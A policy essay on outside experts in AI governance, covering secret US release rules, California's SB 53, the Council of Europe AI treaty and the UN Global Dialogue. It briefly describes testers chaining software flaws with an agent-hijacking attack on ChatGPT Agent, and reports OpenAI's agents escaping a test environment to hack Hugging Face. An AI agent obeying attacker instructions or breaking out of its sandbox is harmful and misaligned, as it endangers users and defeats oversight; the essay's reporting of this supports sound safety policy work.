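Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) objects that no technical experts outside the executive branch oversee the review process. Outsiders cannot confirm this without seeing the framework. Protect Democracy's court filing says the government has shown the framework to private companies, so the companies under review apparently know the rules while most potential critics do not. A declaration in the lawsuit, also from Protect Democracy (2026), quotes a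 warning that the arrangement could "harden into the permanent structure of frontier AI governance" without input from researchers or civil society.

### What specialists know that developers may not

A developer knows its own model better than anyone else, but it rarely sees its competitors' unreleased models. An outside evaluator who works with several companies can notice when a test misses the same fault in all their models, and can tell a drafting group which tests are worth requiring.

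Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, test the whole product, including the login page, the web browser and the permissions as well as the model. Incident responders, who arrive after a break-in, know which records victims wish they had kept and how long an intruder can go unnoticed. Outsiders can also be the first to spot a break-in, as Transluce was with OpenAI's agents.

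In 2025, outside testing led to a change in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched that July to browse websites and use a computer on a person's behalf. Testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two conventional software flaws in it. The flaws seemed harmless at first because the product had other defences, but the testers then combined them with a hijacking attack, which tricks an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

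The combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and posed as the user on websites where that person had logged in. OpenAI reported that September that it had fixed the flaws within one business day. A software specialist might have dismissed the two flaws, and an AI model specialist might never have looked for them. The case also supports including both kinds of expertise in groups that draft rules for testing agents.

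The testers needed early access and a company willing to listen, not a seat in a forum. A seat becomes necessary when fixing the problem requires a rule for every developer. OpenAI could repair its own product in a day, but it couldn't require competitors to test theirs for the same kind of attack.

### What specialists stand to gain

The Center had nothing to sell to OpenAI, but many other specialists sell tests, audits or security software, and they gain customers when a rule requires these things.

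Suppose a committee is deciding how often ten developers must each pay for a $250,000 outside test. A penetration tester on the committee recommends four tests a year, which would bring her industry $10 million a year instead of the $2.5 million from annual tests. She may be right, because developers change their products every few weeks. But the committee should ask her how many serious faults appeared in earlier clients' products between annual tests, and ask someone who does not sell tests to check her answer.

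Other specialists have a reason to be too gentle with developers. A non-profit that depends on a developer for money or early access may hesitate to publish a harsh report the week before the developer decides whether to renew the arrangement, even if nobody threatens it. Its director knows that without access she would have to lay off half her staff.

These two biases do not cancel out. A committee could end up with more frequent tests than it needs and still get reports that are too polite. A specialist's opinion still has value even though she has an interest in the result. Everyone on the committee has an interest, and a tester's fees are small compared with what a developer can lose if a test delays its best model by three months.

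### Disclosure, recusal, pooled funding and legal protection

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Before taking a seat, a specialist could publish a list of everyone who has paid her or given her access to models in the past three years. She should also state whether any of them has the right to read or block her reports before publication. Without that detail, two evaluators could make identical disclosures even though only one was free to publish unfavorable findings.

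A specialist who discloses a conflict of interest to the other members can still vote. Under a recusal rule, she would withdraw from decisions that affect her own income. A penetration tester, for example, could explain how a test works and what it can miss, then leave while the others decide how often developers must buy one. Developers should also withdraw when a committee decides which companies a requirement covers.

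If all three specialists on a small committee sell audits, a broad recusal rule could leave the developers to decide the question among themselves. The committee would need at least one expert with no stake in the audit market, such as a government tester or an academic without industry clients. Federal agencies could also appoint individual experts as special government employees, which would place them under existing ethics rules.

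Pooled funding would keep evaluators from depending on a single client. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent administrator could choose the evaluator for each model. A company that disliked a report would then have no easy way to punish the evaluator who wrote it. The administrator would also need the power to secure access to the models, since evaluators can't do much without it. Evaluators would still have an incentive to recommend more testing, so someone else should decide how much to require.

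Legal protection matters most to specialists who have no agreement with a developer. A researcher who tries to get past a model's safeguards may break the company's terms of use, and could lose her account or face a lawsuit. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main US computer-crime law for good-faith security research. That policy does not bind the companies, and it may not cover tests for problems such as discrimination, which are not security flaws.

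A law could protect anyone who tests only what is necessary, takes no personal data and reports a flaw privately before publishing it. It would have to set a deadline for the developer to respond, perhaps 90 days, so that the developer couldn't keep a researcher silent by ignoring her. Such a law would make it safer to test products already on sale, but it wouldn't help an outsider examine a model during the 30 days before release, when only the developer, the government and some undisclosed partners can use it.

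## How academics shaped California's frontier AI law

Legislators can also gather outside advice before they write a law. In 2023 the US Senate held nine private meetings about AI with invited guests, but Congress has not enacted a frontier AI law. In 2024 California's governor asked three scholars to write a report, and parts of the frontier AI law that the state enacted in 2025 follow it closely.

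### Nine private meetings in the Senate

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. He and three colleagues from both parties held nine AI Insight Forums, closed to the public, between September and December 2023. Miller (2023) pieced together the guest lists and discussions in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*.

The first forum had 22 guests. About 60 percent were prominent figures from technology companies, such as Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The Writers Guild, a civil rights coalition and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, also had seats, according to VentureBeat. More than 65 senators came but could not ask questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who was there, called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent".

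Schumer said in November that balanced and diverse views were a priority (Schumer 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*), and most later forums were more mixed. At the fourth, on uses such as banking and health care, seven of the 16 guests came from industry. But unions had only 13 of the 127 places at the first seven forums. Of the 21 guests at the final forum, on national security, two came from civil liberties groups and one from a union.

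Guests also had little time. The fourth forum lasted two hours, or seven and a half minutes per guest if no senator spoke. Dominique Harrison, who works on racial equity in technology, wanted to say more about how lending algorithms treat communities of color but did not get another turn.

The guests had no draft to amend. After the second forum, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a rights group, said the important part would come when Congress started "putting pen to paper". In May 2024 the four hosts published a roadmap that called for billions of dollars for AI innovation and included proposals on labor, safety and election misinformation. More than a dozen civil society groups responded within about a week with a shadow report. They called for putting the public interest before industry's and for legislating quickly on matters such as racial justice, surveillance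 and climate change.

Partnership on AI's *Meaningful AI Policy Requires Inclusive, Multistakeholder Participation* points out that the senators prioritised innovation even after hearing from experts outside industry. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include companies, academics and charities, organises consultations itself and wants governments to hold more of them. But the roadmap shows that being consulted guarantees experts little influence when someone else writes the text.

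The hosts introduced one AI bill of their own, which would have set up rewards for people who find flaws in AI systems and required reports on finance and the military. They introduced it when they announced the second of the nine forums, so the series had little influence on it. They left broader legislation to the Senate's committees. In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was still describing Congress as unable to agree.

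### A veto and a request for evidence

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, a frontier AI bill by state senator Scott Wiener, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprints Newsom's reasons. He thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

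Newsom then asked for a report from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). All 23 people credited as leaders, advisers, writers or editors belonged to one of those three institutions, and no company or union had drafting power.

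The academics were not fully independent of industry. Li had co-founded an AI start-up, World Labs, and had publicly opposed Senate Bill 1047 before the veto. The group also read Newsom's request narrowly and excluded AI's effects on work, the subject unions know best, before anyone could comment.

The group published a draft in March 2025 and invited comments through an online form with five questions. It received more than 60 submissions, including the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. Academia, business and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. Governor of California (2025) called this "robust public participation", a generous description given the state's population of 39 million.

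The final report of June 2025 summarises the objections and lists the changes to each chapter, which is more than the organisers of most AI summits have offered. However, it does not name the commenters, so readers can't tell whether a developer or a charity asked for a particular change.

### Three recommendations and what became of them

Wiener already had a new bill, Senate Bill 53, which protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. In July 2025 he expanded it, using the group's recommendations (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). He and the legislature were now writing the law, along with the bill's three sponsors, the advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In California, sponsors are outside groups that propose a bill and often help to write it.

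The bill's opening findings repeat several of the academics' principles almost word for word, but the legislature softened some of them before passing the bill. The July findings included a warning about a "significant information asymmetry" between those with privileged access to data and the broader public. In the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the equivalent finding is that access to information about frontier AI would benefit public trust.

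The academics wanted developers to disclose more about where they get their data, how they manage risks, how they protect their models from theft, how they test them before release, and how people use them afterwards. Some commenters asked for confidential or redacted disclosures. The group added a discussion of constitutional limits on compelled speech and put more emphasis on disclosures that people could act on.

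Wiener's July bill dealt mainly with risk, security and testing. It required large developers to publish a detailed safety protocol, a report with each new model, and their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups objected that this was like a bank posting the locations of its security cameras online. They also wanted to replace the new reports with the summaries that developers already publish.

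The final law kept the published safety plan and the reports on new models. But instead of publishing summaries of their internal-use assessments, large developers now send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The act makes these summaries confidential and exempts them from public records requests. Outside researchers lost a source of information about models that can cause harm before release.

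The group recommended requiring developers to report serious incidents and allowing users to report them too. Commenters complained that the draft lacked precise definitions and worried about the cost. In response, the group put more emphasis on starting with a narrow set of harms, so that officials would not get more reports than they could handle.

The July bill gave developers 15 days to report an incident to the attorney general. The trade groups called this too rigid, because a company may not know all the facts by then. They also did not want developers to be responsible for incidents in products that other companies had built on their models. The legislature kept the 15 days and added a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. It also had the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general. Members of the public can report incidents too.

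This recommendation survived better than the other two, but the definition of an incident became narrower. In July, it included a loss of control over a model if it caused property damage. The signed law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

The academics asked whether whistleblower protection should extend to contractors, and suggested covering people who report a danger even when the company has broken no law. After the consultation, they strengthened the passage on people who are not employees. The July bill protected contractors and firms hired to assess risks. The trade groups opposed treating contractors as employees, and feared that anyone who tests a model might qualify.

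The law protects "covered employees", whom the law firm Latham & Watkins describes as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The exclusion of contractors is a serious omission because developers often use them to attack and evaluate models, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes.

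The frontier AI law's whistleblower protections also exclude many employees. Suppose an engineer who runs a developer's billing system learns that a new model can help someone make a pathogen. California's general labor law already protects her if she reports a violation of the company's published safety plan. But if the company has broken no rule, she probably has no protection, because assessing that risk is not her job.

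### Audits and the size of a developer

The academics called outside assessment of risks "essential". In July, an Assembly committee added a requirement for annual independent audits, starting in 2030. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) lists no such requirement in the final bill. Winshell (2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it. But the trade groups' published letter addressed the version without audits, so it does not show who had the audit requirement removed. Commenters had warned in the spring that the auditing industry was immature, and the committee had chosen 2030 for that reason. The shortage of auditors therefore does not fully explain why the legislature dropped the requirement.

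The working group also supported legal protection for independent researchers who test models, but neither legislative summary of the bill includes any.

Lawmakers tied some of the law's duties to company size, which the academics had generally advised against because a small developer can build a dangerous model. The academics accepted such limits mainly to shield start-ups. The Assembly committee added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue, the figure in a recent Anthropic proposal, and the legislature later raised it to $500 million. Developers below the threshold have lighter duties, even if they train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

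### A much less demanding bill

The two bills differ so much that the working group can't take all the credit for the second one's success.

| | Senate Bill 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Had to include specified safeguards | Developer chooses its safeguards, publishes the plan and must follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
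| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the computing cost of training, or 30 percent for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the earlier bill's maximum penalty for a first offence would have been $10 million, ten times the new bill's.

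The legislature had passed Senate Bill 1047 without a working group, so the main change in 2025 was that the governor signed that year's bill. Its lighter requirements gave him an obvious reason to sign. He would also have found it awkward to veto a bill based on a report he had commissioned.

Anthropic, which had given Senate Bill 1047 only qualified support, endorsed Senate Bill 53 shortly before the final votes. OpenAI had opposed the new bill, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), so Newsom did not wait for every large developer to agree. OpenAI changed its mind only later, so its change of position cannot explain why the law passed.

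New York's legislature passed a bill similar to California's by July 2025 without a comparable panel of academics, and both New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A state can therefore pass such a law without an academic report, although the later states could borrow from California.

The report most clearly affected the debate in between. The sponsors of Wiener's bill matched four parts of it to passages in the report. The Chamber of Commerce quoted the report against the bill, pointing out that the academics doubted whether computing power was a good measure of risk. Both sides were now arguing about whether the bill followed the evidence, a narrower question than whether California should regulate frontier AI at all.

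### Supporters, opponents and the first year

The main industry opponents were trade associations, including TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce. No frontier developer appears under its own name on the legislature's September 2025 list of opponents. One opponent argued in July that the bill's paperwork would burden start-ups, but some small AI companies, such as Elicit, supported the bill. The state's union federation and many safety groups also supported it.

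In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog among the safety groups that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model (Fortune, 2026). Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law sets such a low floor, requiring a company only to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

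A bigger test came in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state's law did not cover the attack and that Wiener called this a mistake. The likely reason is the narrower definition of an incident, since the hack caused no reported injuries. The July 2025 wording might have covered the hack if the harm counted as property damage.

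In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to amend it and "expand safeguards" (Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had just suffered a public failure and had good reason to look responsible, but it may also have learned from the attack.

The state's first annual summary of reported incidents is not due until January 2027, so outsiders do not yet know how many reports developers have filed. A state agency must also start recommending updates to the law's definitions by then. Wiener's July bill would have let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer directly, but the trade groups objected to giving one official so much power. Under the final law, the agency only advises, and the legislature must make any changes. Cuéllar and Singer, members of the original working group, are still involved and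 helped write *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report on how California should carry out the law.

The Senate had access to some of the same expertise as California. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers, attended the eighth Insight Forum, which Schumer opened by giving each guest 30 seconds to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Bengio also reviewed the California group's draft, so he could object to specific sentences while the group could still change them.

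## The Council of Europe treaty and the UN: talks led by governments

Only governments can sign a treaty, and they usually write it too. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on the subject. Governments decided that nobody else could join the group that drafted it, finished negotiating in March 2024, and began signing that September. The United Nations admitted a much wider range of participants to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, but that meeting did not negotiate a binding text.

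### Who attended the treaty talks

The Council of Europe has 46 member states and is separate from the EU. It began work on an AI treaty with an advisory committee, which met from 2019 to 2021. Civil society groups took part in all of the committee's meetings, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), and companies and academics could also join its working groups. Hoxtell (2025) reports in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that a 2021 consultation drew 260 responses.

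In 2022, a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over to negotiate the treaty. Only the 46 member states could vote, but the EU and 11 non-member states also took part. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) lists the 11, which include the United States, Canada, Japan, Costa Rica and Uruguay, but not China, India or any African country.

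Hoxtell counts 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry formally involved. As observers, they could speak at the committee's full meetings and propose wording, but not vote. An organisation needed the consensus of the member states to become an observer, so a single government could keep it out. In January 2023 four candidates, including the European Consumer Organisation, presented themselves at a closed session for the heads of member states' delegations. The committee admitted all four, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023).

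### A drafting group for governments only

In September 2022 the United States proposed limiting the drafting group to potential parties to the treaty, meaning governments and the EU. Canada and the United Kingdom supported the idea, according to *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation that followed the talks.

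Accounts differ on whether the committee agreed to the proposal that September. The ICC writes that the committee did not formally approve it by consensus, but that the minutes presented the motion as if it had passed. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a report by the news outlet Euractiv, whose unnamed sources said the United States had put pressure on the Council's secretariat. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) treats the September decision as settled.

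In January 2023, the committee had a chance to reverse its decision to exclude observers from the drafting group. Six civil society observers, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Conference of INGOs, had written to the committee's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, asking to join the group or at least watch it. Four member states supported closer observation, and the ICC names Slovenia and Austria among the sympathetic delegations. Then the UK and the EU suggested keeping the decision, and the other countries agreed.

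Slovenia and Austria belong to the EU. The European Commission negotiated for all 27 member states and, in Hoxtell's account, managed their coordination tightly. This may explain why Slovenia and Austria did no more than sympathize.

Euractiv reported that the United States wanted to stop countries' positions from becoming public. Officials gave Hoxtell two reasons, speed and candour, and said that leaks had already complicated the talks. This is a reasonable concern. If a negotiator hinted that her government might accept a weaker exemption and the press reported it, her minister might order her to take it back. But the committee could have let a few observers watch on condition that they kept the discussion confidential.

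The observers also argued that their exclusion broke with the way the Council had drafted its modernised data protection treaty. Schneider replied that involving many parties in a negotiation did not mean opening every step to all of them.

The rule also kept companies out of the drafting group. Meta and Microsoft attended the January meeting but could not join the group, while Costa Rica and Uruguay, which have little AI industry, could. On paper, at least, the two governments had more drafting power than the two companies.

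### What observers could still do

Schneider proposed a procedure to keep the observers involved, and the committee endorsed it. The full committee would meet before and after each session of the drafting group, and observers could propose wording at the earlier meeting. A few days after the drafting session, they would receive the new text with the reasons for each change, and they could comment until the end of the next full committee meeting.

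This was better than the single round of comments that many forums offer, but it worked less well than planned. The drafting group's documents were confidential, so observers could not show them to their own members. This was a problem for a body like the Conference of INGOs, which represents other organisations. A member organisation that visits prisons, for example, might never see a clause about AI in prisons.

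Civil society groups told Hoxtell that they often repeated their written comments aloud at full meetings to make sure somebody had noticed them. Observers also had little time to read drafts. In *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, De Capitani expected them to have less than 24 hours with the revised text at the final meeting in March 2024. He is a trustee of CAIDP Europe, whose parent organisation had signed the letter to Schneider, but his estimate follows from the agenda, which put the drafting session first.

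The observers still won some changes. Hoxtell credits civil society with helping to secure Article 16, which requires governments to assess AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. He also credits it with a sentence saying that national security work outside the treaty must still respect international law, and with language on environmental assessments in the official commentary. Government officials confirmed to him that the groups' arguments had influenced the text. The officials had reason to make their procedure look inclusive, but the changes they described are specific.

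Groups could also campaign outside the talks. For *Beyond Code* (2024), Ki, Long and colleagues, who were master's students in Geneva, interviewed six people from civil society organisations that had followed this treaty or the EU's AI Act. They concluded that advocacy and public pressure can give such groups some influence when they have little direct access to decision-making.

### How the treaty came to treat private companies

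In December 2021 the advisory committee recommended that the treaty cover AI activities whether they are "undertaken by public or private actors". Civil society groups wanted the same throughout the negotiations.

Schneider's first draft, dated June 2022, may already have been limited to AI systems run by the public sector. Statewatch, which published the draft, describes it that way, but *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI* describes an early draft that also covered AI used in providing goods, so the two may be describing different versions. In comments that September, several delegations, but not the UK's, said the treaty should cover the private sector.

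The United States told the other negotiators from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and let governments opt out. The United States, Canada, Japan and the UK preferred to leave companies out unless a government opted in.

The dispute over whether the treaty should cover private companies lasted until nearly the end of the talks. It produced a stalemate at the committee's January 2024 meeting, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The United States and several allies had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. In response, dozens of organisations, including ARTICLE 19, signed an open letter asking the negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally.

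Under Article 3 of the final text, each government must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to those actors or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

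Suppose a bank uses an AI system to refuse someone a loan. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's obligations to private actors, so once the treaty binds Norway, the customer should be able to get information about the system and challenge the decision. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures but hasn't said what they are, so a customer there might get the same rights, weaker ones or a voluntary code. But if a city hires a company to rank applicants for public housing, the treaty's full obligations apply in both countries, because the company is acting for a public authority.

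Hoxtell describes the result as a victory for the opt-in side. That is mostly right, although a government that joins the treaty cannot ignore private companies altogether. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, welcomed the treaty but was disappointed that it covered companies less fully than public bodies.

The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, which already binds them. The treaty therefore matters most for companies in countries without such a law, where its wording is also loosest.

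As of October 2026, the Council of Europe's AI treaty did not bind anyone. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026.

### Closed doors and fixed positions

The treaty became weaker while governments negotiated it. Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, found from the available negotiation documents that the level of protection had fallen. De Capitani compared the first draft with the December 2023 version and noticed that an article on prohibited AI practices had disappeared. Negotiators were also considering, in several places in the text, requiring governments only to "seek to ensure" that safeguards existed.

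The closed group may well have made such changes easier. If one delegation asked to replace "ensure" with "seek to ensure" in a clause on telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, an observer in the room would hear which country asked and why. She could informally suggest a narrower exception, or tell a newspaper in that country what its government was doing. An observer who received the text days later, with a short explanation, would have fewer options.

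The closed group is less clearly to blame for the exclusion of most companies. Congress had not passed a law on AI, so the Biden administration could give orders to federal agencies but had little authority over private developers. Its negotiators would have had the same problem if AlgorithmWatch had taken part in the talks. Civil society groups also knew about the dispute in time to campaign on it, but still lost.

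The United States had no vote on the committee, but it could refuse to sign. Many EU governments, including France and Germany, thought wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text. They could compromise on the treaty's rules for companies because the AI Act would protect people in the EU regardless.

According to Hoxtell, the United States wanted the treaty to cover AI used for national security, partly so that countries with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on that use. Civil society also opposed an exemption. But EU governments had not given the Commission a mandate to negotiate on the subject, and the final text exempts it. De Capitani, writing before the talks ended, suggests that the United States and its allies favoured the exemption. If Hoxtell's later account is right, civil society agreed with the most influential government in the closed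 group and still lost, because the EU's position was fixed.

Companies did well without joining the drafting group. They wanted high-level principles, a narrow definition of AI and no conflict with existing rules, and most governments wanted much the same. Hoxtell notes that companies' attendance at full meetings dropped considerably after a consolidated draft came out in July 2023. They seem to have decided they had little to worry about.

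Letting observers into the drafting group would therefore probably have improved some details and shown the public who was weakening them, but it is unlikely to have brought private companies fully into the treaty. The governments that wanted a stronger text may also have gained very little by giving it up. The United States signed the treaty in September 2024, but Hoxtell thinks the Trump administration is highly unlikely to ratify it.

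### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance discusses how to respond. The Assembly adopted the founding resolution by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

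The resolution gives the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General runs an open call for candidates and recommends a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members. The selection must consider expertise, a range of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

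The limit on affiliations restricts one company to at most two of the 40 seats, but it does not limit the industry as a whole. If five developers each had two employees on the Panel, they would hold a quarter of the seats without breaking the rule. A cap on each category of interest, like the one-third limit that ANSI uses for safety standards, would limit the industry's total share.

The Panel's limit of two members per nationality helps countries with little AI industry, because the United States and China together can fill only four seats. But a large share of the people who test frontier models work in the United States, and they have to compete with every other American AI researcher for two places. The quality of the Panel's advice may therefore depend on how easily its members can consult outsiders.

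Readers can learn from disclosure that a Panel member's laboratory receives money from a cloud company, but disclosure does not by itself stop her from drafting the passage on the price of computing power. The Panel would need a recusal rule to prevent that, like the one a standards committee might apply to a penetration tester.

The Panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Aneja and Gupta (2026) write in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the report acknowledged the widening gap between what AI can do and how well its risks can be managed. They work for Digital Futures Lab and want civil society to have a stronger role at the UN, and they complain that the Panel rarely connected harms to the companies and governments responsible. The Panel's forty experts come from many countries and may find it easier to agree that power is concentrated than to agree on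 who has too much of it.

### Two days in Geneva

More than 3,000 people took part in the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, including delegations from 163 countries, over three times the number of Council of Europe members. More than 1,000 organisations outside national governments were represented, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Representatives of companies, universities and civil society groups could register, but people could not attend in a purely personal capacity (eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). A warehouse worker whose employer monitors him with AI would have needed a union or another organisation to send him.

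In the months before the meeting, participants from outside government sent in written suggestions on AI and on how to organise the Dialogue. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. At the meeting, participants could sign up to speak in the thematic discussions. They could also apply to co-chair one, as Rebecca Finlay of Partnership on AI did. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society organisations, gave a keynote during the high-level governmental segment.

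In that speech, published by the Association for Progressive Communications as *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Chima told the ministers and diplomats that he felt uneasy. He said governments had not finished working out how to govern the internet and were now under great pressure to design institutions for AI. The keynote at least let a civil society speaker tell governments directly that they were moving too fast.

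Most organisations had much less time, if any. If everyone had met in one room for seven hours on both days and no government had spoken, 1,000 organisations would have had about 50 seconds each.

The United States did not take a full part in the process. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that it also missed the Dialogue's formal launch in September 2025, although Microsoft and Meta joined the discussion there. American companies could therefore present their views at the meeting, but other governments could not ask the United States whether it would support a rule that bound those companies.

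### What reached the official summary

The Dialogue's two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. The organisers had told speakers that their points would be "for consideration" in it, so participants could supply material, but the co-chairs controlled the drafting.

UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging. One was that AI could bring large benefits if countries weighed its risks and built real capacity. The others were the divides in computing power, data and skills; the protection of human rights, and especially of children; and the need for governments to cooperate with each other and with outside groups.

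Some of this matches requests from several civil society coalitions, which wanted support for technical skills and institutions, and human rights safeguards at every stage of an AI system's development and use. But developing countries had also demanded more infrastructure and skills at the Dialogue's launch, and the UN was defending human rights long before it discussed AI, so the co-chairs might have included both points even if civil society had not asked for them.

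The coalitions' request that the summary include "red lines" is a better test because it demanded more. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists these red lines, including bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons. None of these bans appears among the four areas of agreement. This is unsurprising, because some of the 163 governments use the kinds of surveillance that the coalitions want to ban, and the co-chairs wanted points that nearly everyone could accept.

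Aneja and Gupta found that the discussions also largely left out AI in war and domestic surveillance. They want a formal route by which evidence from civil society and affected communities can shape the Dialogue's priorities and findings. The simplest version would be a public table that lists each proposal and shows whether the co-chairs used it and why. With more than 1,000 organisations involved, the co-chairs' staff would have to group similar proposals, but they must already do something like this to write a summary.

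The UN meeting was far more open than the Council of Europe's drafting group, but much less was at stake. The summary didn't require any government to change its laws, so none had much reason to keep civil society out of the meeting. If the Dialogue starts to produce commitments, some governments may ask for a closed group there too.

### Giving companies a seat for a stated role

The Center on International Cooperation at New York University published *Tech at the Table*, a paper on companies in international AI talks, eight days after the co-chairs' summary came out. The paper argues that companies already take part in these talks but nobody has properly defined their role. It asks who participates and why, how organisers use what companies tell them, and what accountability follows.

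Its survey of 32 private-sector actors found that a plurality favoured stronger mandatory accountability. It also found that the respondents engaged unevenly with these talks, faced fragmented requirements and had trouble turning international expectations into internal practice. A plurality is the largest group but not necessarily a majority, and in a sample this small, one or two different answers could change which group is largest. Companies that answer a survey on UN governance may also be unusually willing to accept rules. Still, the survey gives diplomats a reason to ask companies what they want before assuming that they will all oppose a binding duty.

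The paper proposes three principles. Role-based participation would give a company access based on the knowledge it can contribute rather than its size and wealth. Independently assessable reporting would require companies to provide information that outsiders could check. Structural accountability would build responsibilities into the process in advance, so that they would not depend on a company's goodwill.

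The Dialogue's organisers could apply the first principle by asking each company to register for a particular role. The table shows one way to do this.

| Role | What the company could contribute | Interest it should declare |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Results of safety tests and records of incidents | Avoiding costly duties |
| Cloud or chip supplier | Prices, capacity and waiting times for computing power | Selling more of it |
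| Small AI developer | Gaps in local-language data and the cost of following rules | Exemptions and cheap computing power |
| Business that uses AI | Failures with real customers or patients | Moving legal duties to developers |

Under a role-based system, Microsoft would attend a session on the divide in computing power as a cloud supplier. The chair could ask how much computing power it planned to offer in West Africa, at what price and under whose law. A hospital group from Ghana, registered as a user, could then say whether it could afford that price. At the launch in 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for narrowing the gaps between countries and stressed the part that private investment could play. He could still make his general case for investment at the session, but he would also have to respond to the hospital group.

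Microsoft also develops AI models and sells software to governments, so it could ask for three roles and speak three times as often as the hospital group. The organisers could allow each company one role per session and make it declare the others. Someone would have to decide which companies fit which role. A company could also refuse to answer a difficult question. The UN cannot compel it to answer, but the chair could record the refusal in the summary.

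Assigning roles would not help much if the organisers assigned them only to companies. A union could represent workers whom employers monitor, and an independent specialist could check the test results that a developer presented. Without roles of their own, these participants would have to share whatever speaking time was left.

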